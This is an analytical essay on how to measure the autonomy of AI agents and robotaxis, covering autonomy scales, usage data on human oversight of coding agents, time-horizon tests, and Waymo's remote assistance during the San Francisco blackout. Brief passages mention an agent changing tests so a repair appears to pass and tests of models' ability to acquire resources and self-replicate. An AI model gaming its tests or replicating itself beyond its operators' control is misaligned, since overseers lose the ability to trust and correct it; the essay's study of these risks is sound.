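The ratings were meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues judged each choice mainly by how it affected people's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skills. They argued that automation changes what people do and can give them new work in coordinating with the machine. For example, the nurse who no longer takes the pulse now has to judge whether an alarm is false.

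### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base a scale on what remains for the user to do. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. To illustrate the levels, they imagine one user asking five times for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, its tools and the computer it works on stay the same each time.

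| Level | User's role | How the work goes | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. | Control everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan. The user edits it, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis. | Edit the agent's work or take it over |
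| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which literature to explore further. | Comment, pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a login, a key to a paid tool or a yes to something important. | Approve, refuse or supply what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, from the plan to the polished report. | Read the logs or switch it off |

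Levels 3 and 4 are the easiest to confuse, because the agent contacts the user at both. At level 3 it asks what the report should be like, while at level 4 it has already picked a format, a casual document in bullet points, and asks the user only to confirm it.

The example supports the main claim of Feng and colleagues, that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent can be at level 1 because its developer makes it wait for instructions, and a weak one can be at level 5 if its task is simple enough. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

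In this scheme the user can be another AI. If a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialist medical agent, the chatbot is the medical agent's user. The medical agent could be at level 1, waiting on its user for every instruction, even though no human is giving those instructions. Anyone who quotes a level should therefore say who the user is.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's tools or surroundings changed. They suggest finding the level with an "assisted evaluation", in which an evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, *T*, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, the evaluator adds the help an approver would give, then the help a consultant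 would give, and so on until the agent reaches *T*.

This test doesn't quite fit their definition, which is about how much involvement the developer designed in. The test measures the least help an agent needs, which is closer to how independent it could be. For example, an agent designed for level 3 might ask for the user's views at every stage but carry on if nobody answers, so it could pass the test at level 5. The result also depends on *T*. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks alone and 90% with approvals is at level 5 if *T* is 70% and at level 4 if *T* is 80%.

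Other scales use the same numbers differently, so a buyer learns almost nothing from an advertised "level 3 agent" unless the seller names the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the user-role scale of Feng and colleagues with two others. At level 3 on Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's scale, the system does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. On the scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, level 3 means that the person and the AI collaborate as equals. On Feng's, the user may have no way to take over at that level. Morris's group also use the word "consultant" for the AI, while Feng's group use it for the user.

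### Reading the code

Some of the limits on an agent are settings that anyone with access to its code can read. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to rate agents from these settings without running the agents. This costs less than a trial, and the agent can't do any damage during the evaluation. They read the orchestration code of applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. Orchestration code passes text between a language model, its tools and its users.

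They looked for five attributes and rated each as lower, middle or higher in autonomy:

- **Actions:** the system can only converse, can use tools set up in advance, or can run any code it writes.
- **Environment:** it has restricted access to the internet and computing power, works inside a sealed-off container, or can reach both the internet and the machine it runs on.
- **Orchestration:** the developer has fixed the exchanges between agents in advance, has only limited their number, or has set no limit.
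- **Human in the loop:** the agents always consult a person, consult one about when to stop, or never consult anyone.
- **Observability:** users get a dashboard or explanations, the system keeps logs, or it keeps no record.

Each attribute corresponds to something in the code. For the human in the loop, the developer sets a parameter to "always", "terminate" or "never". With "always", the agent prompts a person for input after every step, but it may continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. With "never", it doesn't wait for anyone once it has started.

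Three researchers scored ten applications for autonomy. Seven received the highest rating for human involvement, which means their agents never consult a user, and eight received the highest rating for actions. GPT-Academic always consulted its user but received the highest rating for actions, environment and orchestration. A single score would not have shown this combination, which matters to anyone relying on the user to catch mistakes.

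The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so the setting the raters looked for doesn't show everything an agent can do.

The parameter for human input can mislead too. An application may have one agent that talks to the user and several others, set to "never", that do the work, as was roughly the case in two of the ten applications. "Never" then describes most of the agents but not the application as a whole, so the rating depends on what counts as the system. The code also doesn't show what happens when a person is consulted. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several searches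 is more autonomous than one that needs it after every click, and conclude that it might depend on which actions need approval.

Their first two attributes measure what they call impact, not independence from operators. Internet access makes an agent more powerful whether or not somebody approves each page it opens. In Feng and colleagues' terms, this is agency. Someone assessing an agent's risk needs both the impact and oversight ratings, but only the oversight ratings help show how independent the agent is of its operators.

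Perhaps the most practical finding is that most developers kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, though one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that would have kept its code inside a protected container. Whoever sets a framework's defaults can therefore influence how independent thousands of later agents are, without making a decision about any particular one.

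### Recording what people do

Settings show what an agent may do without its user, but not how much of that freedom it uses. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on use between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its own coding agent. For agents its customers had built, it sampled 998,481 individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message, but couldn't link them into sessions.

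Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

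The rise is evidence about the most ambitious uses but tells us very little about ordinary ones, because nearly every percentile below the 99th barely moved. Turn length is also an awkward measure of independence, since an agent can fix a bug without help in 45 seconds or work for 40 minutes until the user gives up. A faster model would look less independent because it does the same work in shorter turns. Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is an imperfect proxy. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which applies a similar measure to Claude Code data collected outside Anthropic, doesn't propose a definition of autonomy.

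A count of interventions is closer to what most buyers want. An intervention is any human act that changes what the machine does during a task. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence than turn length because it shows that people helped less while results improved. But the staff of an AI company are unusual users, and Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded.

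Claude estimated that, for customers' agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex had some kind of human involvement. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic checked some of these classifications by hand and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. However, customers may have staff who review the results later, and the figures would miss this because Anthropic can't see it. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, and some of the calls may have come from tests rather than real work.

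### Why approvals fall while interruptions rise

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to have every action approved automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. The increase looks like growing independence, but experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about 10 sessions.

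The two trends fit together because approvals and interruptions are both ways to oversee an agent, one before it acts and the other while it works. Suppose that an agent wants to make twenty edits and the twelfth is wrong. A new user approves the first eleven edits and refuses the twelfth, so never has to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and stops it after noticing the mistake. The experienced user interrupts more often but intervenes only once, compared with the new user's twelve times. An analyst who counted only interruptions would conclude that the new user's agent was more independent.

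Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent rather than stop supervising it. That is plausible, but the company also offers other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. New users may approve individual actions because that is the default. People who disliked the agent's mistakes also probably stopped using it before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the later figures. Whether either way of supervising catches the errors that matter is a separate question.

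The interruption rates seem low partly because Anthropic counts them by turn. A later study by the company found about four turns in a typical session. If every turn had the same independent chance of being interrupted, about 19% of four-turn sessions would have at least one interruption for new users (1 − 0.95⁴) and about 31% for experienced users (1 − 0.91⁴). These figures are rough because real interruptions probably cluster in difficult sessions.

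An agent can also limit its own independence by asking the user questions, even when it is permitted to work alone. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic trains Claude to stop and ask, so the agent's apparent dependence on its user is partly the result of its developer's decision.

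The later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Each user prompt led to about ten actions by Claude on average, and sometimes to more than 100.

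The split between planning and execution is much more informative than turn length. It shows that a typical coding agent is largely independent of its user in execution but much less so in planning, a difference that a single level of autonomy could not express. Turn length also varied with who had control. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude controlled the planning.

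A prompt set off about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. Unexpectedly, the agent did more on its own for experts, who could have supervised it most closely. This is possibly because experts give more precise instructions, so the agent needs to come back to them less often. If so, the agent's independence during the task depends partly on the quality of the help it received at the start.

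Like the earlier study, this one depends on a model's reading of transcripts. It also leaves out non-interactive use, in which nobody exchanges messages with the agent as it works. Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity, and agents are likely to be most independent of their users there. The published figures are therefore least informative about the cases that people worry about most.

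### What a machine could do alone

Evidence about possible independence comes mostly from tests. The best-known measure is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is how long those people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

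METR finds this point by fitting a curve to the results. In a simple form, with *t* for the human length of a task, *h* for the model's horizon and *k* for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

When t equals h, the probability is one half. If a model has a horizon of five hours and *k* is set to 1 for illustration, it would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person 75 minutes and 95% of tasks that take about 16 minutes. A user who can tolerate only a few failures therefore has good reason to let the model work alone only on tasks far shorter than its horizon.

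In its February study, Anthropic compared METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with the 99.9th percentile of turns in Claude Code, then about 42 minutes. It warned that the two are not directly comparable, because METR's figure measures how long a person would take and the Claude Code figure measures how long the agent ran. A model might take 20 minutes to finish a task that would take a person five hours. A 42-minute turn could then contain more work than that task, and the gap between the two figures would not measure unused independence.

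Anthropic nevertheless concluded that people give models less freedom than the models can handle, and called the difference a "deployment overhang". This is a larger-scale version of the under-reliance described earlier. Anthropic's better argument is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly between releases of new models. If users were giving the same model more freedom each month, it could probably have handled more from the start. But, as Anthropic accepts, improvements to the product and a change in the tasks could have produced the same smooth increase.

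The latest horizon reflects the limit of the test more than the ability of the model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports METR's value for Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours. METR warned that this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. The true value could be 17 hours or 50, and comparing it with a better model's would be meaningless until METR has longer tasks. In the same passage, Anthropic writes that the model "could work for" at least that long, which confuses the time a task takes a human with the time the model runs. The company had warned readers about this confusion four months earlier.

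A time horizon also leaves out the things that make people intervene in real work. During the test, nobody interrupts or changes their mind halfway through, and mistakes have no consequences outside the test. A high horizon is good evidence that a model could do certain tasks unaided, but it is no evidence that people let it work that way.

### What it means for an AI to lead

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads". Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. The index counts Claude as leading work that people still supervise, whereas the leader of a project ordinarily sets its direction and supervises everyone else.

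The rise may well be real and important. But a reader who sees only that Claude leads a quarter of the research will probably assume that people have withdrawn from that quarter, which isn't what the index measures. A company could raise such a number without reducing supervision, by letting Claude plan more of the work and checking the plans. To complete the claim, Anthropic would have to say which decisions Claude makes independently of the researchers and how often they step in.

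The share of code that Claude writes raises a similar problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as the amount of generated code has grown. As Claude has become more independent in writing code, the company's progress has come to depend more on the people who review it.

A company's ratings of its own work also need outside checking. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR concluded that the survey was little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. People can easily make the same mistake with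 any scale by watching for a machine to reach the top level, when most of the consequences may come at lower levels.

### The case for and against levels

The Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon in 2012 to stop debating how to define levels of autonomy. Its task force of retired senior officers, technologists and academics was unanimous, according to Bradshaw and colleagues, that the definitions were irrelevant to the real problems. The board objected largely to how developers had misused Sheridan's levels. They had read the levels as an order of increasing difficulty, assumed that a vehicle stays at one level, and planned their research to progress from each level to the next.

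Bradshaw and colleagues also object that levels treat very different kinds of work, such as reasoning and acting, as equivalent, and encourage people to think of activities as a sequence when many happen at once. They add that levels describe how a person and a machine divide the work, whereas the hard design problems are about how the two work together. An engineer who learns that a machine should be at level 6 still doesn't know what it should display, when it should ask for help or how a person should take over.

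Their most damaging objection is that the levels don't always have an order. Suppose one coding agent plans a whole repair by itself but asks before each edit, while another edits freely but follows a plan its user wrote. The first is more independent in planning and the second in execution. Which is higher overall depends on whether the person asking cares more about the plan or the edits.

Defenders of levels can reasonably reply that a scale may be accurate as a description even if people misuse it as a development plan. They can also point to the four separate ratings, which appeared twelve years before the board's report and address the complaint that one number can't describe a whole machine. Rating each function separately would correctly record the difference between the two coding agents in the example.

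Levels are also useful in experiments, where researchers need to vary one thing at a time. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored a range of levels in a task where people controlled a changing situation. Researchers had proposed intermediate levels to keep operators involved, so that they would understand what was happening and cope better when they had to step in. To test this idea, researchers needed a way to define an intermediate level.

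Results from such experiments may not carry over to real workplaces, though. Jamieson and Skraaning disagree with the human-factors researcher David Kaber about levels, but they agree with him that existing models of levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that research should move from artificial situations to the problems that designers of real systems face.

The best argument for a scale is that people need a simple way to set permissions. A manager can't give every employee a 40-page profile of a coding agent, but she can say that it must ask before it deletes anything. A level works well as this kind of limit, for one function and one set of people, but not as a grade for the whole machine. Averaging several levels makes the grade even less reliable, because the distance between levels 2 and 3 may not equal that between levels 5 and 6.

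In Anthropic's February study, Claude scored the autonomy of customers' agents from 1 to 10. Sending automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6, and moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9. Anthropic treats these scores as comparisons, not precise measurements. Here too, they suggest that sending reminders needs less human direction than moving chemicals, but not that it is 2.6 times as autonomous.

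### A worked case: bugs at a software company

Suppose a software company wants to know how independent its coding agent is of its programmers when fixing reported bugs. The company first checks the agent's settings, which let it edit files and run tests without approval but require a programmer to approve each fix before customers receive it. The company then looks at the records for 200 bugs. In 120 cases, the agent proposed a fix that passed the tests, and nobody intervened after the initial request. In 50 cases, it succeeded after somebody answered a question or interrupted it. In the other 30, it failed and a programmer did the work.

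The company can now say that the agent proposed working fixes for 60% of these bugs independently of its programmers. It delivered none of them to customers independently, because a person approves every fix. Citing only the 60% could therefore overstate the agent's independence.

To estimate possible independence, the company restores its code to its state before each repair and runs the agent on the same 200 bugs, with nobody available to help. The agent's fixes pass the tests for 150 of them, or 75%. This figure can be compared with the 60%, unlike a time horizon with the length of a turn, because both percentages count the same bugs and use the same standard of success.

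Before deciding from this that its programmers step in too often, the company should compare the two repairs for each bug that the agent fixed both with help and without it. A programmer's interruption may have led to a simpler repair that will be easier to maintain, and the tests don't measure that. The company should also check how the agent behaved in the 50 cases it failed alone. An agent that stops and reports that it is stuck takes up some of the company's time, while one that changes the tests so that its repair appears to pass would make the 75% unreliable.

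## Finding what the machine depends on: remote staff, networks, power and suppliers

A machine can run for months without human intervention and still stop within a second if a supplier's computers fail. When the software company ran its coding agent with nobody available to help, the agent still needed rented servers, a working login and a language model from another firm. The company's 75% figure doesn't account for these dependencies, because the trial removed only the programmers.

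A withdrawal test finds what a machine depends on. The tester lists each thing the machine needs, works out what would happen without it, and records how long and how safely the machine keeps working.

### How to run the test

1. List what the machine needs while it works, including people, networks, power, data, money and suppliers.
2. For each item, find out what happens if it disappears, arrives late or is wrong.
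3. Record how long the machine continues its task, and what condition it is in when it stops.
4. Repeat the test for items that are likely to fail together.

To see what a car does when it loses outside support, a tester can disconnect it in a simulator or on a closed track, but should not do so in traffic. The tester can also study an accidental outage, which has the advantage that the manufacturer couldn't prepare for it.

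Invoices and staff rotas are a good start for the list, but they leave out people the operator doesn't pay, such as a police officer who spends ten minutes getting a stuck automated car out of a junction. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles.

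Step 3 requires two results because a machine can stay safe while failing to finish its task. Aurora's driverless trucks can ask remote specialists for advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, says that a truck must stay safe even if no specialist responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. A truck that does this protects other drivers but doesn't complete its delivery. Aurora also says that its system is designed "to operate safely without them", but this doesn't show that a truck can finish a delivery without remote specialists.

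Some dependences are more urgent than others. A robotaxi may need advice within seconds, a charger within hours and a mechanic within weeks. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo describes its remote agents as a relatively small part of the staff who support its fleet, and lists mechanics, electricians, depot managers and security guards among the rest. So most of the people a robotaxi depends on are probably in or near its city, and they attract much less attention than the agents because the car can run without them for longer.

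### Robotaxis and their remote staff

Remote assistance is advice or information that a person sends to a vehicle while the vehicle continues to drive itself. In remote driving, a person at a distance directly controls the vehicle's movement. Waymo says it uses only remote assistance. Each agent answers a request from one car, usually within seconds, and then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another.

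In February 2026, Waymo said that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles a week. A week has 168 hours, so:

3,000 vehicles ÷ 70 agents ≈ 43 vehicles per agent

4,000,000 miles ÷ (70 agents × 168 hours) ≈ 340 miles per staffed hour

These ratios are already dated. The fleet had 4,488 vehicles by the end of November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, each would cover about 64 vehicles, but Waymo has said it will adjust its staffing as the cars improve.

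The second figure is compatible with almost any rate of requests for help, not just one every 340 miles. If agents spend a quarter of their time answering questions that take 15 seconds each, each agent answers 60 an hour, or one for about every six miles the fleet drives. If the same number of agents spend a tenth of their time on problems that take six minutes each, each agent handles one an hour, or one every 340 miles.

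The total of 70 staff also covers different kinds of work. It includes a specialist team that responds to collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. The agents' tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Some of the 3,000 vehicles are presumably always parked or charging, so an agent has fewer than 43 moving cars to help. A sensible company would also staff for the busiest hour, leaving agents idle for much of the rest of the day.

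Even the number of requests would not show how much the cars need help. Waymo says that a car may ask for more context even when it could confidently proceed without it, and that the cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an agent answers. The company therefore argues that the raw number of requests isn't material to judging its system. That's fair, but a better measure is how often a human answer changes what the car does.

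### What the companies told Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for that measure in February 2026. He wrote to ask how often their cars used remote assistance and in what share of cases a person's input altered the car's plan. All seven declined to say how often their staff intervene, according to his office.

Waymo called the data a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also listed its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, although the same letter gives the two numbers needed to estimate it roughly. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said its figures were changing too quickly to be a guide to the future and could not be compared with other companies' without a standard measure. These reasons support setting a standard definition but only weakly justify publishing nothing.

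Markey's office treats the companies' refusals as a reason to doubt their claims of autonomy. The refusals justify asking a regulator to obtain the numbers, but they don't show that the numbers are bad. A company whose cars almost never needed help might still want to hide how it achieved this.

The letters give more detail on what the remote staff can do. Tesla's employees can give advice, change a route, move a car a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says in its letter that this lets them move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

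Waymo has a more limited tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. In February the company said it had never used the tool outside training. In 2025 an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, checked whether the agents' work met the industry's definition of remote assistance, and Waymo reports that it did. That result supports the company's claim that nobody drives its cars remotely, but it doesn't show how much the cars depend on the agents' advice.

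Remote driving is a bigger dependence than remote assistance while it lasts, but it can make a visit to the car unnecessary. Suppose a Tesla and a Waymo are both stuck behind a fallen tree, and neither can find a way out on the advice it receives. A Tesla employee may be able to back the car out from a desk in Austin, while Waymo may have to send somebody. Tesla's cars depend more on remote staff for their movement, but they may depend less on tow trucks than Waymo's do. Which fleet needs more help overall depends on how often its cars get stuck, and neither company has published that.

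All the companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, an American federal agency, into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it shows that the safeguard can fail. It is also why step 2 includes wrong help, since a car that would cope with no answer can still do something illegal if it gets a wrong one.

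Markey's office puts more weight on latency, the delay as a signal travels between car and agent. Waymo's median one-way latency is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half its agents work. The office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous level for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second is unlikely to matter much when an agent takes several seconds to read and answer a question. The wait for a free agent can be far longer, as happened in San Francisco.

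### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. It knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic. A little after 7 p.m., a Waymo spokesperson said the company had suspended its service (Mission Local, 2025). The fleet was back on the roads on Sunday afternoon.

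Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the blackout, gives the company's explanation. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally request confirmation from a person before going. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But with so many lights out at once, the requests backed up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

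The 7,000 crossings don't measure the cars' independence from remote staff, because Waymo doesn't say how many followed a human confirmation. They do show that the cars could cross without working traffic lights, at least while remote staff answered promptly.

Suppose ten agents can each answer two requests a minute from cars, or 20 in total. If 15 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits. If a power cut doubles the rate to 30, the queue grows by ten a minute. After 12 minutes, 120 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait six minutes. The agents are working as fast as before, but to someone on the street it looks as if nobody is answering.

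Waymo has two centres in the United States and two in the Philippines, and it can move work between them if one fails. This protects it against losing a centre, but not against all the cars in a city needing help at once. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will take cars out of service or call in more staff if necessary. That addresses the problem of many cars needing help at once, although Zoox didn't say in its letter how quickly it could do this.

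Before Waymo published its account, Smith had suggested several possible causes, which he labelled as speculation. The cars might have lost all wireless contact, or they might have rejected every suggestion from the agents. Or the company might have sorted and assigned requests poorly once there were too many, which could create "spiraling delays". Waymo's account best fits the last explanation. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system handles each car separately.

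Late help from remote staff may even be worse than none. Waymo told Markey that a car which loses contact with remote staff can continue driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over. A car waiting in a queue for help is still connected, so it may not pull over. If cars stayed put for that reason, cutting the connection would have cleared some junctions sooner. Waymo hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to tell.

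Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's main remedy was nevertheless a software update that gave the cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively". Hiring more agents might have cleared the queue just as well, but it would have left the cars as dependent on people as before. The update reduces that dependence but also removes some of the human checks Waymo had introduced "out of an abundance of caution". Whether that was wise depends on how often the agents had been preventing mistakes.

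The results so far for a Waymo robotaxi look like this:

| What is missing | What the car does | How long it carries on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | Treats junctions as four-way stops, sometimes after asking for confirmation | Hours, if answers are prompt | The blackout |
| Prompt answers from staff | May wait, sometimes in traffic | Until it gets an answer or resolves the question itself | The blackout |
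| Any contact with staff | Looks for a place to pull over | Long enough to park | Waymo's description |
| Charging | Drives until the battery runs low | Hours | True of electric cars generally |
| Mechanics and cleaners | Drives until a fault or a dirty seat takes it out of service | Days or weeks | A rough estimate |

The blackout tested only some of the rows, and none in isolation, because several things failed together. That combination made it useful. A planner who removed one item at a time would have found that the cars could handle dark traffic lights and that the agents could handle ordinary requests, but would have missed the effect of several failures at once. An earthquake could remove lights, networks, power and clear roads together, and leave the police too busy to move stalled cars. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During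 Crises* (2025), Koopman says that regulators would be "derelict" not to require some proof that a company can handle an earthquake.

### One car, two verdicts

Suppose Waymo brings the same car to London, where a service isn't expected until 2027, according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026). The car stops at a dark traffic light, sends an agent a request to proceed, and drives on once the agent approves it.

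The car is probably not autonomous under the rule in J3016. SAE International objects that the popular use of the word obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside entities for "important functionality", and it would call a car that needs an agent's answer cooperative. Waymo could argue that the confirmation was not important if the car would have crossed safely without it. But if the car would have waited until someone replied, the confirmation was important by any ordinary standard. Applying the rule therefore requires the result of a withdrawal test.

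Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the same car is travelling autonomously. The agent never controlled its motion and turned to another car after answering, so nobody was monitoring this one "with a view to immediate intervention". If the car regularly stopped in junctions during power cuts, that might count against it under the other half of the Act's test, which is about safe and legal travel, but the car would still have been autonomous while it blocked the road.

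The verdict is also hypothetical because Part 1 of the Act, which contains these definitions, was still marked as prospective in the official text of June 2026.

Both verdicts are right, because the *y* in the full autonomy claim is any outside entity under J3016 but only certain individuals under the Act. The difference would be even clearer if Waymo replaced the human agent with a computer in a data centre. The computer could legally count as part of the car's equipment, and no human adviser would remain, but the car would still stop at the dark traffic light if the connection failed.

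The Act takes some account of dependence, since a driverless taxi service would need a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. The car can still be autonomous under this arrangement, because the operator could detect problems through automatic alarms and respond by sending a tow truck, and neither involves watching the car in order to intervene immediately in its driving. Zoox is a harder case. It told Markey that its staff monitor the robotaxis in its fleet, but can't drive them and aren't "in the loop" until a car requests help. If Zoox came to Britain, a court might have to decide whether suggesting a path counts as intervening in the driving.

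The official notes to the Act come closer to a withdrawal test than the Act itself, whose definition depends on whether anyone *is* monitoring the car. According to *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), a vehicle isn't capable of travelling autonomously if somebody is *required* to monitor it to keep it safe or legal. On this reading, the Uber car in Tempe didn't become autonomous when its safety driver looked away, because it still needed her to watch. The notes' reading seems better, since a machine shouldn't count as more independent just because somebody stopped paying attention.

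J3016 also has a numbered scale, which treats dependence on remote staff differently than the standard's passage on the word "autonomous" does. When a Level 3 system can't continue driving, it may rely on a person, in the vehicle or at a distance, to take over or stop the vehicle safely. A Level 4 system has to reach what the standard calls a minimal risk condition by itself, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and turning on the hazard lights. A car can therefore request advice from remote staff and still be Level 4, if it can stop safely without it.

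Smith argues that the blackout exposed a gap in this scheme. If a Waymo keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help, it is properly Level 4. If it simply pauses in a lane of traffic in a way that a human driver wouldn't, he thinks Level 3 is arguably more accurate. For four years he has pressed SAE International to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Under the current text, the right condition depends on the circumstances, and stopping in place is one of the options.

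He is right that what matters to everyone behind the car is how it behaves while it waits. But under J3016, manufacturers assign a level according to what they designed the system to do, and a failure in practice doesn't automatically change it. A stalled car could therefore keep its Level 4 label. The level reflects how independent the manufacturer intended the car to be, so a buyer or a city needs a withdrawal test to find out whether it is that independent in practice.

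### An AI agent's servers, accounts and money

The software company can apply the same procedure to its coding agent. The agent consists of a model, which another firm runs on its own servers, and a program that gives the model access to the company's files. If the model provider's servers fail, the agent stops immediately, perhaps halfway through an edit. If the company loses access to the service where it stores its code, the agent can continue repairing its local copy but can't submit the result. If the company's bank card expires, the agent keeps working until the prepaid credit runs out, then stops.

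Each result should include how easily the company could replace what it lost. If it can switch to another provider's model in an hour, it needs a provider, but not this particular one. If it has spent a year adapting its instructions to one model, it may depend on that supplier far more than you would guess from the contract. The company can be sure only by trying the switch before it becomes necessary and testing the other model on the same 200 bugs.

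A dependency can do more damage by supplying wrong inputs than by failing completely. For example, if a test server mistakenly reports that every test has passed, the agent may submit broken repairs all night.

A robotaxi can't buy its own electricity, but an AI agent might conceivably earn money, open an account and rent its own server. It would then depend less on its operator, though it would still depend on the server's owner. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published *RepliBench*, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to obtain resources, copy itself to other computers and keep running there. The best models at the time could do many of the separate tasks, such as renting computing power from a cloud provider, but they struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies of themselves running reliably. The institute concluded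 that they did not pose a credible threat of self-replication.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December, the institute reported success rates above 60% for two leading models on its self-replication tests, but still judged that a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. Developers have released much stronger models since both reports came out, so new tests could well have a different result.

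Even a perfect score would be evidence only of what a model could do. The coding agent in the example uses servers that the company rents, through accounts in the company's name, and doesn't try to find others. It therefore still depends on the company for them, just as an employee who could easily start her own business still depends on her salary. The institute also tests skills separately, although in practice they must all work together. If an agent needed to succeed at five steps in a row and had an independent 80% chance at each, it would complete the sequence only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

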